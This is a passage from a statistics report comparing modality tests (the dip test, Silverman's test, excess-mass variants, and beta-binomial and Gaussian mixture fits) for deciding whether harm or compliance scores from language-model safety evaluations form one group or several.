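The smaller peak's share of the responses limits the statistic, because a second interval can't add more than that share. This makes the dip test much less sensitive to isolated scores than Silverman's test. In the earlier example with 199 scores in a cluster at 0.2 and one at 0.8, a second interval around the isolated score adds only 1/200, or 0.005. The limit also makes real but small groups hard to detect. If 5% of a model's scores form a separate group, the dip of the true distribution is at most 0.025, but about 5% of samples of 200 from a uniform distribution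 have a dip of nearly 0.04 or more by chance.

### The dip test on results from language models

In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) used the dip test on results from GPT-4 and Llama-3.1. They asked each model to paraphrase texts by 25 authors so that software could no longer recognise who wrote them. For each author, they measured how far the software's accuracy score fell.

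With Llama-3.1 and one type of detection software, the falls for 13 authors lie between −0.02 and 0.36, and those for the other 12 lie between 0.69 and 0.95. We can calculate the statistic from the paper's scores, using an interval from 0.15 to 0.36, which contains 11 of the 25 authors, and one from 0.69 to 0.95, which contains 12. At L = 0.81, the first captures 0.44 − 0.21 × 0.81 and the second captures 0.48 − 0.26 × 0.81, both about 0.27. A single interval covering both groups captures 0.92 − 0.80 × 0.81, which is also about 0.27. The second interval therefore adds about 0.27, and the dip is about 0.13. Shokri and colleagues report a p-value that rounds to 0.000.

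The falls for GPT-4 are more evenly spread, with no gap wider than 0.13. The same calculation gives a dip of about 0.08, and the reported p-value is 0.270. With only 25 authors, this result leaves open whether GPT-4's results have one peak or two.

### Why the p-value uses a uniform distribution

To compute a p-value, the analyst needs to know how large the dip tends to be when the true distribution has one peak. But the null hypothesis covers every one-peaked distribution, and they don't all produce the same dips. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution as the reference because, in large samples, it is the least favourable case, the one-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip. A flat density is on the border of having two peaks, so any chance shortage of scores in the middle creates a trough. If a dip is too large to be plausible for a uniform distribution, it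 should be even less plausible for other one-peaked distributions. (The protection is not perfect, since Mächler notes that the uniform distribution is "not quite" the least favourable.)

The p-value is the share of uniform samples of size n that have a dip at least as large as the observed one. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the dip, so the same uniform samples work for scores from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 5. The diptest package interpolates the p-value from a table based on about a million uniform samples for each of 21 sample sizes. It can also simulate new samples. Hartigan and Hartigan's example, a set of 63 ratings of statistics departments, has a dip of 0.0595 and a p-value of 0.087. Mächler concludes that there is not enough evidence against unimodality.

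### Why this makes the test conservative

Most one-peaked distributions curve downwards at the peak, and chance has to overcome that curvature to create a second peak. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the density has height f at its peak and a second derivative of size |f″|. Within a distance t of the peak, the cumulative curve bends away from a straight line by an amount proportional to |f″|t³. The random error in the staircase over the same stretch is proportional to √(ft/n). Chance can produce a false trough only where the error is at least as large as the bend. The two are equal when t is proportional to (f/(n|f″|²))^(1/5), and the error is then proportional to

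(f³/|f″|)^(1/5) × n^(−3/5).

A uniform density has no curvature, so false troughs can stretch across the whole scale, and its typical dip shrinks only as n^(−1/2). Dips from a curved peak shrink faster, by a further factor of n^(−1/10) relative to the uniform cut-off. Going from 100 scores to 10,000 lowers the ratio of dip to cut-off by another 37%, so the test becomes more conservative as the sample grows. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 scores from ten one-peaked distributions, and the dip test rejected unimodality in no more than 0.2% of samples, even at a stated false-positive rate of 10%.

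A test this strict also misses real peaks. Maechler and Ringach give an example with 100 scores, 50 from each of two normal clusters whose centres are three standard deviations apart. The true distribution has two modes by the 2s rule, but they note that the test usually finds no significant result. The true distribution's excess-mass statistic is about 0.033, so its dip is about 0.017. Random variation makes the sample's dip larger, but usually not large enough to reach the cut-off, which is roughly 0.05 for 100 scores.

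The p-value can change with the reference distribution. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tested whether the Mexican stamp data have one mode, using the same statistic but computing the p-value in three ways. The uniform reference gave 0.030. The other two, described next, both gave zero from 500 simulated samples.

### Matching the peak's height and curvature

In 1998, Cheng and Hall proposed replacing the uniform distribution with one whose peak resembles the peak in the data. They proved that, in large samples from a one-peaked distribution, the excess-mass statistic depends on the shape of the density only through the factor (f³/|f″|)^(1/5), with both quantities measured at the mode. The analyst therefore needs to estimate only one number,

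d = |f″| / f³,

and draw the reference samples from a distribution with the same d. The number has no units. If the scale becomes twice as wide, f halves and both f³ and |f″| fall to an eighth, so d stays the same.

Every normal distribution has d = 2π, or about 6.28. The method uses a beta distribution if the estimate from the data is lower than this, and a rescaled Student t distribution if it is higher. The Student t distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

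| Distribution | d | Typical statistic, relative to a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Beta with both parameters equal to 2 | 3.56 | 12% larger |
| Normal | 6.28 | same |
| Student t with 1 degree of freedom | 19.7 | 20% smaller |

A moderate error in d has little effect on the simulated statistics because of the fifth root. Overestimating d by a factor of two makes them only about 13% too small.

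This method requires two smoothing bandwidths, one to estimate the height of the density and another to estimate its second derivative, both at the highest peak of the smoothed curve. Cheng and Hall used the bandwidths that would be best on average for a normal distribution with the same variance as the data. As with the rule of thumb, this treats the gap between two clusters as ordinary spread, so the estimated peak may be too low and too blunt. If it is, the simulated statistics are larger and the test is less likely to reject unimodality.

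The method also takes only the peak into account. In theory this is fine for very large samples, but in samples of ordinary size a long tail or a shoulder can affect the statistic. In simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the method worked well for simple shapes but less well for complicated ones. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, it wrongly rejected unimodality in about 1% of samples of 1,000 observations from one single-peaked distribution and 11% from another.

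### Drawing samples from a modified curve

Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal kept the excess-mass statistic but drew the reference samples from a curve that follows the whole shape of the data. They start with the smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth, which Silverman also used, and correct its shoulder and its unreliable curvature at the peak before drawing any samples.

The test for k modes works as follows:

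1. Compute the excess-mass statistic Δ from the scores, comparing k + 1 intervals with k.
2. Find the critical bandwidth for k modes and draw the smoothed curve at that bandwidth.
3. Estimate the second derivative at each mode and antimode using a separate, plug-in bandwidth.
4. Replace a small piece of the curve around each of these points. The new piece keeps the location and height of the turning point but has the curvature from step 3.
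5. Replace a small piece around any shoulder, so that the slope is zero only at the modes and antimodes.
6. Draw many samples of size n from the modified curve and compute Δ for each one. The p-value is the share of samples in which it is at least as large as in the data.

The method is automatic but still depends on smoothing. The plug-in bandwidth determines the estimated curvature, which can even have the wrong sign, so that the curve bends upwards at a supposed peak. The program then has to use a different bandwidth. The user must also set how far each replacement extends. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues kept this distance very small so that the total area under the curve stayed close to 1. If all the modes and antimodes lie inside a known interval, the user can instead use the critical bandwidth for that interval, which improved the results for two difficult distributions in their simulations.

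They proved that the test's false-alarm rate approaches the stated rate as the sample grows, provided the density has a continuous slope, a finite number of modes and antimodes, and some curvature at each. Harm scores can break these conditions. If a model often refuses, the density of its scores may be highest at a score of 0 and drop abruptly to nothing there. Model B's scores are evenly spread, so their density has no curvature. For flat scores like these, the uniform reference is exactly right, and I would trust the ordinary dip test more.

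### Testing two modes against more

Suppose a model's scores fall into three equal groups, with refusals spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, partial answers from 0.4 to 0.6 and full answers from 0.8 to 1. Three intervals capture an excess mass of 1 − 0.6L. Two intervals capture 2/3 − 0.4L if each covers one group, or 1 − 0.8L if one stretches across two neighbouring groups and the other covers the third. Compared with the better of these two options, a third interval adds the most at L = 5/6, where it adds 1/6, or about 0.167. In the earlier two-block example, a third interval would add nothing.

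Unlike the dip test, the modified-curve test has a version for k = 2. In large samples, the distribution of Δ depends only on the value of d at each mode and antimode. With two modes there are three such points, and step 3 estimates the curvature at each one separately, which the Hall and York correction to Silverman's test could not do.

The null hypothesis here is that there are exactly two modes, not "at most two" as in Silverman's test. If the true distribution has only one, the curve at the critical bandwidth for two modes contains a mode and an antimode that the true distribution lacks. The estimated curvature at these points has no true value to converge to, so the theory no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. In simulations, the test for two modes still worked well on most one-peaked distributions, but it rejected too rarely on one designed to be difficult. This is another reason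 to start by testing for one mode and increase k by one each time.

Finding the best two or three intervals takes much longer than computing the dip. For large samples, the multimode package offers an approximation that searches a grid of levels. Users of the package should report whether they used this approximation.

### Fisher and Marron's test

In 2001, Fisher and Marron proposed another test for any number of modes. It also starts with the smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth for k modes, but it measures how well that curve fits all the scores. If G is the cumulative version of the curve and x₁ to xₙ are the scores in increasing order, the statistic is

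T = Σ [G(xᵢ) − (2i − 1)/(2n)]² + 1/(12n).

This is a Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard measure of fit. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is the height halfway up the staircase's step at the i-th score. A large T means the smoothing needed to leave only k peaks has distorted the distribution. To get a p-value, the analyst draws new samples from the smoothed curve and repeats the calculation on each.

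Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found the test's false-alarm rate erratic. With a stated rate of 5%, the test wrongly rejected a single peak in 36.6% of samples of 50 from a one-peaked distribution with heavy tails, but in only 0.6% of samples of 200 from another. Heavy tails may cause false alarms because scores far from the centre force a wide bandwidth, which then fits the centre badly. The test is also sensitive to rounding. On the stamp thicknesses as recorded, they found that it rejected every number of modes from one to nine. After they added a little random noise to separate tied measurements, it no longer rejected seven modes. I would not use this test on harm scores.

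### Reading a dip p-value

The pulsar paper discussed earlier wrongly describes its dip p-value as the probability that the distribution is unimodal. Shokri and colleagues make a milder version of that mistake when they write that a small p-value suggests the data are unlikely to come from a unimodal distribution.

When a test rejects unimodality for a model, the probability that the model is bimodal depends partly on how common bimodal models are. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models with a test that rejects unimodality for 1% of unimodal models and 50% of bimodal ones. If 200 of the models are bimodal, the test correctly rejects unimodality for about 100 of them and wrongly rejects it for about 8 of the other 800, so about 93% of the rejections are correct. If only 20 are bimodal, there are about 10 correct rejections and 10 false ones, so about 50% are correct.

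Large p-values need even more careful interpretation with the dip test than with most other tests, because the dip test calculates them against a uniform distribution. If the true distribution has a single curved peak, a dip large enough to give a p-value of 0.3 would usually occur in far fewer than 30% of samples. An evaluator who gets such a result can repeat the analysis with the modified-curve test if the original plan included it.

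## Grades, counts and exact zeros: adapting the tests and fitting mixtures

The tests described so far are designed for continuous scores, which almost never tie, but harm scores usually do. Many judges give whole-number grades from 1 to 5, StrongREJECT scores can take only nine values, and a compliance rate based on 20 responses can take 21. On some datasets, most scores are exactly zero.

### How ties create false modes

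Suppose a judge gives 100 responses a grade of 3 and another 100 a grade of 4. Treated as ordered categories, these grades form one peak that covers two neighbouring categories. But a kernel density estimate puts equal bumps at 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth. By the 2s rule, two such bumps a distance g apart stay separate peaks until the bandwidth reaches g/2, which is 0.5 here.

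Silverman's test compares that 0.5 with the critical bandwidths of new samples drawn from a smooth curve. These samples are not rounded to whole grades, so their critical bandwidths are usually much smaller. They also shrink as the sample grows, while the 0.5 stays the same. With enough responses, the test will therefore reject because of the rounding alone.

The dip test has the same problem. A one-peaked cumulative curve can jump at its mode but is continuous everywhere else. Graded scores make the cumulative curve jump at every grade, and where it jumps by p, a continuous curve must be at least p/2 away from either the top or the bottom of the jump. Only one grade can be at the mode, so the dip is at least half the share of the second most common grade.

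For example, shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across five grades have a single peak, but their dip is 0.10. The 5% cut-off for 100 scores is roughly 0.05, so the test rejects unimodality. With a finer scale, the same problem appears at larger sample sizes. If a judge uses all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 equally often, the dip is at least 0.005, and the cut-off falls to that level at roughly 10,000 scores.

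Yes-or-no scores are the extreme case, because their dip statistic is exactly half the share of the rarer answer. With 200 responses, the test rejects unimodality whenever the rarer answer makes up more than about 8% of them, regardless of how the prompts' true compliance rates are distributed.

### What random noise repairs

One remedy for tied scores is to add a small random number to every score before testing. The excess-mass tests in the multimode package do this automatically when they find ties. According to Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the package draws each number uniformly between minus and plus half the smallest gap between two different scores.

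When grades are whole numbers, the smallest gap between them is 1, so the noise turns a grade of 3 into a random number between 2.5 and 3.5. The density of the noisy scores is then a histogram with touching bars, and its peaks are exactly the grades that are more common than their neighbours. The shares in the example above now have a true dip of zero. Noise of only 0.1 in either direction would leave empty gaps between the grades, and the test would still detect five clusters.

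A single odd score can therefore make the noise too narrow to fill the gaps between whole grades. If 199 responses have whole grades and one has 3.1, the smallest gap is 0.1 and the noise extends only 0.05 each way. Averaging two judges' grades causes a different problem. If the judges usually agree, whole grades are common and half grades are rare, so each whole grade becomes a separate peak. Noise can't fix this, but testing each judge's grades separately avoids it.

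Noise also makes the p-value random, so the analyst should repeat the test with many sets of noise and report how much the result varies. The noise leaves a density made of flat blocks, so the ordinary dip test is safer than the modified-curve test, as it is for other scores with flat densities.

### A test designed for grades

Instead of disguising grades as continuous scores, the analyst can define a mode directly as a grade that is more common than its neighbours. A run of equally common grades counts as one mode if the grades on both sides are rarer, and the lowest or highest grade needs to beat only its one neighbour. The test then compares the observed counts with the best-fitting set of frequencies that has a single mode:

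1. Pick a grade as the possible peak. Find the frequencies closest to the data that never fall before that grade and never rise after it. Wherever neighbouring grades break this pattern, replace them with their average, and continue until none do.
2. Repeat this for every possible peak and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.
3. Measure the misfit as G = 2 Σ nᵢ log(nᵢ/eᵢ), where nᵢ is the observed count for grade i and eᵢ is the fitted count.
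4. Draw many new samples of the same size from the fitted frequencies, and repeat steps 1 to 3 on each, including the choice of peak. The p-value is the share of new samples in which G is at least as large as in the data.

Here is an example with 200 responses.

| Grade | Observed | Best one-peaked fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |

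The counts fall from 80 to 20 and then rise to 40, so the fit replaces the last three counts with their average. G is 6.8, and roughly 4% of samples from the fitted frequencies would have a value at least this large, so the test narrowly rejects a single mode at the 0.05 level. The fit makes grades 2 to 5 equally common, which makes false peaks most likely to arise by chance, so the test tends to reject too rarely.

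We can apply the same test to Bin Safi's experiment, in which the counts from four of the eight judges had a second peak at compliant answers. If we treat the responses as independent, the p-values are between 0.3 and 0.4 for gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-oss-120b, and a little above 0.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Only the counts from Claude Opus 5, with 114 evasive and 179 compliant answers, give a p-value below 0.001. All four p-values are probably too small, because the 900 responses came from only 100 requests in nine jailbreak styles. An evaluator with data like this should resample whole requests instead of single responses.

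*UpSafe°C* (2025), a paper on a method for adjusting a model's safety behaviour, grades responses to harmless prompts that look risky. The original model fully refused 26.23% of the prompts, partly refused 2.20% and fully complied with 71.57%. After training with the paper's method, the shares were 30.11%, 9.70% and 60.19%. With 1,000 responses, G would be about 240 before training and 110 after, so both sets of grades clearly have two modes, even though partial refusals became more than four times as common.

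The number of modes still depends on how finely the scale divides the middle. If 100 responses get grades from 1 to 5 with counts of 30, 12, 11, 10 and 37, there are two modes. Combining grades 2 to 4 into one category called "partial help" gives 30, 33 and 37, which has only one.

### Bayesian estimates of the number of modes

Bayesian methods can estimate the probability that a discrete distribution has one mode, two modes or more. People often mistake a p-value for this probability. The estimate depends on the chosen model and on the prior, the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data.

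*BayesMultiMode* (Basturk, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that does this in two stages. It first fits a mixture with deliberately too many components, using a prior that shrinks the unnecessary ones. The fit produces thousands of plausible distributions instead of one best estimate. The package then counts the modes in each, using the same definition as the test above. If 960 of 1,000 distributions have at least two modes, the probability of multimodality is 0.96.

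For counts, the package can use shifted-Poisson components. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. Adding a fixed whole number to each count raises the mean without changing the variance, so a component can form a narrow peak at a high count. *Flexible Negative Binomial Mixtures for Credible Mode Inference in Heterogeneous Count Data* (Cross, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2024) proposes more flexible components for skewed data.

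Data on missed loan instalments resemble the scores of a model that usually refuses. In *Bayesian Mode Inference for Discrete Distributions in Economics and Finance*, Cross, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2023) studied how many instalments 4,329 clients of a Spanish financial institution had missed. Most clients had missed none, and there was a small second peak at four. Silverman's test, Hall and York's version of it and the dip test did not reject a single mode at the 0.05 level (p = 0.50, 0.10 and 0.33), but the Bayesian method gave a single mode a probability of only 0.04.

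Basturk and colleagues report a similar disagreement on counts of repeated DNA sequences. Six standard tests gave p-values between 0.19 and 0.998 for a dataset in which the Bayesian method favoured four modes. They attribute this partly to the tests' assumption of continuous data. Low power is another possible reason, especially since multimode adds noise to ties in three of the six tests. On a second DNA dataset, the method gave a single mode a probability of 1 but placed it at 6, although the most common count was 7. Basturk and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the chosen components describing the data well.

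That limitation applies to safety scores, because a 1-to-5 grade or a count out of 20 has an upper limit, and none of the package's built-in components does. But the package accepts results from other software, so an analyst could fit a mixture of binomial distributions elsewhere and use BayesMultiMode only to count the modes.

### Modelling counts out of N

When an evaluator collects N responses per prompt and counts the compliant ones, a beta-binomial model can separate the differences between prompts from the noise in each count. It assumes that the prompts' true compliance rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that each response to a prompt is an independent draw at that prompt's rate. The probability of k compliant responses is

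P(k) = C(N, k) × B(k + a, N − k + b) / B(a, b),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from N, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely.

The distribution of true rates is U-shaped if *a* and *b* are both below 1. If only *a* is below 1, it has one peak, at 0. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to repeated attempts at harmful requests and often found *a* below 1 and *b* below 2. Those fits are U-shaped only when *b* is also below 1.

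They advise fitting the model directly to the counts. Converting each count to a rate and fitting a beta distribution to the rates treats a noisy rate from a few responses as exact. In their simulations with 159 requests, ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of a and b than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000.

An evaluator testing for bimodality should not use a model that already assumes the answer. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with an assumed beta distribution for each prompt's rate and update it with the observed responses. This is reasonable for estimating each prompt's rate, but an evaluator who started with a = b = 0.5, for example, would assume a U-shape before seeing any data.

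A beta distribution also can't have two peaks away from the ends. Suppose half the prompts have a true compliance rate of 0.35 and half have 0.65. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a and b both close to 5, which gives a single peak at 0.5. The analyst should therefore compare the beta-binomial with a mixture of two fixed rates:

P(k) = w × Bin(k; N, p₁) + (1 − w) × Bin(k; N, p₂),

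where Bin(k; N, p) is the probability of k compliant responses out of N at rate p, and w is the share of prompts with the first rate. A common way to compare the models is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 log L + q log n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, q is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of prompts. The model with the lower BIC wins. The mixture has three parameters and the beta-binomial two, so with 200 prompts the mixture pays an extra penalty of log 200, or 5.3. In the example with rates of 0.35 and 0.65 and 20 responses per prompt, its better fit lowers −2 log L by about 14 on average, so it would usually win.

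A beta-binomial and a mixture of two binomials can both have two modes. The table compares a beta-binomial with a = b = 0.5 to an equal mixture of two binomials with rates 0.146 and 0.854, which has the same mean and variance.

| Compliant responses out of 20 | Beta-binomial | Two fixed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 2.1% |

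In the first model, the prompts' compliance rates cover the whole range and are most common at the ends. In the second, the language model complies with each prompt at one of two fixed rates. The analyst can use BIC to choose between them, but still has to count the modes of the chosen model, because two fixed rates that are close together produce only one peak in the counts.

Both models assume that repeated responses are independent draws at a constant rate, which may be false. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt across several sampling settings, and a prompt's rate may change with the setting. It also classified partial answers separately, so a prompt with 20 partial answers has the same compliance rate of zero as one with 20 refusals.

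At temperature 0, repeated sampling may add no information. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) sampled each of 370 prompts five times at that setting. For both models tested, the judge's safety label never changed between repeats, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. Each prompt's count in such data is 0 or 5, so the two peaks come from the lack of randomness in the sampling.

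### Handling exact zeros

When many scores are exactly zero, the analyst can report their share and test the remaining scores separately. Suppose 120 of 200 responses score zero. The analyst would report a share of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, and then the result of a modality test on the other 80 scores. The test's power depends on those 80 scores, not all 200.

The two results don't show whether the full distribution has two modes. If the other 80 scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, they form a second group, well separated from the refusals. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the full distribution has a spike at zero and a flat tail, with only one mode. A test of the 80 scores should find a single mode in both cases.

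The ordinary dip test on all 200 scores can distinguish them, because it allows a jump at the mode. The true dip is 0.10 in the first case, well above the cut-off of nearly 0.04, and zero in the second. This works only if the other scores are continuous. If they are grades, the analyst should use the test for grades on the full set.

Counts of zero need a different model, since a prompt with a small compliance rate can also get no compliant responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution could not describe its success rates, and added a separate share of requests whose true rate is zero. If that share is z, the probability of a zero count becomes

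P(0) = z + (1 − z) × P_bb(0),

where P_bb(0) is the beta-binomial probability of a zero count. With few responses per prompt, the data may not determine z precisely.

### What BIC and Gaussian mixtures test

For continuous scores, many analysts fit Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of normal distributions, and choose the number of components by BIC. A program starts with a guess at the centre, spread and share of each component. It calculates the probability that each score came from each component, uses those probabilities to update the guesses, and repeats until the values settle. A single normal distribution has two parameters and a mixture of two has five, so with 200 scores BIC prefers the mixture only if it lowers −2 log L by more than 3 log 200, or 15.9, where L is the maximised likelihood.

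A bootstrap likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value for the same comparison. The analyst calculates how much the second component lowers −2 log L, generates many samples from the fitted single normal, and fits both models to each. The p-value is the share of samples in which the second component lowers −2 log L at least as much as it did in the data. The usual chi-squared table doesn't apply, because if there is only one component, the second one's centre and spread have no true values to estimate. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues point to the boot.comp function in the R package mixtools, which runs this test for m components against m + 1.

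Both methods test whether one normal distribution adequately describes the scores. This null hypothesis is much narrower than that of a modality test, which allows any distribution with one peak, so it is easier to reject.

Zhang and Wang compared the two approaches on simulated data. Two of their cases are equal mixtures of two normal distributions whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, so by the 2s rule both have two modes. BIC chose two components in both cases, but the mode test in R did not reject a single mode, with p-values of 0.251 and 0.055. Zhang and Wang consider the test's results correct, but it failed to detect the trough, which is only 13% lower than the peaks, in samples of 600. The two cases are the same distribution on different scales, so the p-values probably differ because of chance differences between the samples.

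BIC correctly selected two components here, and the distribution also had two modes. But with enough data, BIC would still select two components if their centres were only 1.5 standard deviations apart, even though the distribution would then have a single mode.

Skewed scores can cause a worse error, because BIC may choose two components when there is only one group. Suppose 200 harm scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, so they are most common at 0 and become steadily rarer. (Fewer than 1% would be above 1, which makes little difference here.) A single normal curve fits this shape badly, since it is symmetric and extends below 0. We can get a rough two-component fit by cutting the scores at 0.35:

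| | Share of scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 83% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Above 0.35 | 17% | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Using these values for the two components lowers −2 log L by at least 65 on average, about four times the penalty of 15.9. The program's best fit would lower it further. BIC would choose two components with as few as 40 such scores, and the bootstrap likelihood-ratio test would usually reject one component. An evaluator could easily describe the result as a large group of nearly harmless answers and a small group of harmful ones, although the true distribution has one peak and nothing separates the groups.

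The analyst can guard against this by fitting a single skewed distribution, such as a gamma or a skew-normal. If it has a lower BIC than the mixture of two normals, the evidence for a second component came from the skew. Counting the modes of the fitted mixture is better than counting its components, but the count still depends on whether the components have the right shape.

Ties also cause a problem for Gaussian mixtures. If many scores are exactly zero, a component can centre on zero and keep narrowing, which raises the likelihood without limit. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum spread, but then BIC depends on that setting and will almost always favour a separate component for the zeros. The analyst should remove the zeros before fitting the mixture and report their share separately.

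## Error rates, sample size and the choice of test

An evaluator choosing among these tests needs to know how often each one gives a false alarm and how often it detects a real second mode. Large-sample theory gives little information about how a test behaves with 50 or 200 prompts, so statisticians estimate both rates by simulation. They draw many samples from a distribution with a known number of modes and count how often the test rejects unimodality.

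### Five tests on the same distributions

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues built 25 distributions, ten with one mode, ten with two and five with three. They drew 500 samples from each distribution at each sample size, and the tests that need resampling used 500 resamples per sample. The table shows how often each of five tests rejected the hypothesis of a single mode at the 5% level. The columns for M1 and M6, which have one mode, show the false alarm rate, and the columns for M12 and M13, which have two, show power.

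| Test | M1, n = 1,000 | M6, n = 1,000 | M12, n = 200 | M13, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman's test | 0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 37.2% |
| Dip test | 0% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Silverman's test with the Hall and York correction | 5.2% | 11.8% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Cheng and Hall's test | 4.8% | 11.2% | 92.6% | 4.8% |
| Modified-curve excess-mass test | 5.2% | 4.6% | 75.2% | 27.6% |

With 500 samples, the uncertainty is about ±1.9 percentage points for a rate near 5% and ±4.4 for a rate near 50%, so the differences between 4.8% and 5.2% are within sampling error. The table leaves out Fisher and Marron's test, which rejected in 96.6% of the M12 samples but has the erratic false-alarm rate described earlier.

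On M1, three of the tests have false-positive rates close to the stated 5%, while Silverman's test and the dip test never reject. M6 is harder because its density is almost flat between 0.4 and 0.6, so random variation there can look like a gap between two modes. On M6, two of those three tests produce false positives at more than twice the stated rate. Only the modified-curve test stays near 5%, though it rejected 8.8% of the time with 200 scores from M6.

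M12 resembles a model that gives very little help on half of the prompts and a lot, in varying amounts, on the other half. One cluster of scores is at 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the rest spread widely around 0.75. The uncorrected Silverman test almost always misses the second mode. With 50 scores, Cheng and Hall's test found the second mode in 48.0% of samples and Hall and York's version of the Silverman test found it in 17.4%, but with 200 scores the two tests found it equally often.

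A third mode can be much harder to detect than a second. With 200 scores, the modified-curve test rejected the hypothesis of two modes in 95.6% of samples from one three-peaked distribution but in only 13.4% from another. The latter had groups of 45%, 22% and 33% centred at 0.26, 0.50 and 0.79, which is roughly how a noisy judge's scores for refusals, partial answers and full answers might be distributed.

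### Why the ranking reverses for a small second group

In M13, 95% of the scores form a broad cluster around 0.30 and the other 5% form a very tight one around 0.97. A model with this distribution usually gives a little help but answers one prompt in 20 almost completely. With 200 scores, the Hall and York version detected the second mode every time, while the dip test never did.

The size of the smaller group limits the dip statistic, so a group containing 5% of 200 scores can't bring the dip up to the cut-off, however far it is from the main group. The critical bandwidth depends mostly on the distance between the groups. Merging M13's two peaks takes a bandwidth of about 0.15, nearly three times what the rule of thumb gives for the same data, and a one-peaked sample of this shape is unlikely to require one that large.

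Cheng and Hall's test and the modified-curve test use the same statistic as the dip test, so they share its weakness here. They do better than the dip test only because they compare the statistic with a lower cut-off. Moving from the 5% to the 10% level raises the modified-curve test's power on M13 from 27.6% to 75.8%, which suggests that the statistic often falls just short of the 5% cut-off.

The Hall and York version performed well, but one isolated score can make it reject. With only 50 scores from M13, it rejected in 85.8% of samples. A sample of 50 has at least two scores from the small group only 72% of the time, so one isolated score must have been enough in many of the other samples. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues also gave this test the correct interval, 0 to 1, in advance. Harm scores have the same natural limits, although the test's assumptions fail if many scores are at the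 ends.

### How far apart two groups need to be

Kreider (2026), in *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality*, varied the distance between two normal clusters, each with 250 points and a standard deviation of 1. The true distribution has two modes once the centres are more than 2 apart. The first column below shows the distance at which each test reliably rejected a single mode at the 5% level. The other two show false alarms in 1,000 samples of 300 points from a normal and a uniform distribution.

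| Test | Distance needed | False alarms, normal | False alarms, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified-curve excess-mass test | 2.7 | 2.3% | 23.1% |
| Critical-bandwidth test | 2.8 | 0% | 6.0% |
| Dip test | 3.0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| Folding test | 3.5 | 0% | 5.0% |

The folding test was the least sensitive of the four tests. It folds the data about a central point and measures how much the variance falls.

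With 500 scores and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, the dip test would need the groups' centres to be about 0.3 apart on the harm scale to detect two groups. The clusters in Maechler and Ringach's example above were also about three standard deviations apart, but there were only 100 scores, and the dip test usually missed them.

The 23.1% in the last column shows why the ordinary dip test is safer for evenly spread scores, such as Model B's at the start of the report.

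I would be careful with the critical-bandwidth row because its results may not apply to Silverman's version of the test. Kreider describes the test as comparing the data with samples from a uniform distribution, whereas Silverman draws the samples from the smoothed data. Kreider's own tests, which detect unusually wide gaps between neighbouring scores, were slightly more sensitive than the excess-mass test, but the one based on the height of a peak in the smoothed spacing also rejected a single mode in 98.3% of the uniform samples.

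### An audit on simulated language-model data

The simulations in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* are closer to an evaluator's problem because they account for differences between test items. Each artificial dataset imitates measurements taken inside a language model as it reads texts about 64 concepts, and the texts vary in how many clues they give to the concept. The simulations include 1,000 datasets for each of 12 settings where the measurement varied by degrees, and 50 for each of 12 settings where it had two states.

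The dip test gave no false alarms on the 12,000 graded datasets but detected only 18 of the 600 two-state ones, or 3%. The mixture rule, which required BIC to favour two components by more than 10, selected two components in 69% of the two-state datasets but also in 46% of the graded ones. The comparison is not quite fair to the mixture rule, because both methods were applied at three clue levels but only the dip test's cut-off was corrected for having three chances to reject.

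A third method did far better than either. It fitted several graded models and several two-state models to most of the concepts, then compared how well each family predicted the rest. It chose two states in 599 of the 600 two-state datasets and in none of the graded ones. However, every graded dataset came from one of the method's candidate models. The same comparison with only one simple model of each kind chose two states in 989 of the graded datasets. Of those, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets in which the concepts differed most in how many clues they needed. At a given number of clues, some concepts had passed their threshold and others had not, so a gradual process looked like two states. An evaluator's prompts also differ in difficulty, and a model of harm scores that ignores this could wrongly indicate two states for the same reason.

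The dip test's 3% rejection rate may not be a failure. In a second set of simulations, based on recordings of brain activity, the two components were about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart. Those distributions have one mode by the 2-standard-deviation rule, so not rejecting unimodality was the correct result.

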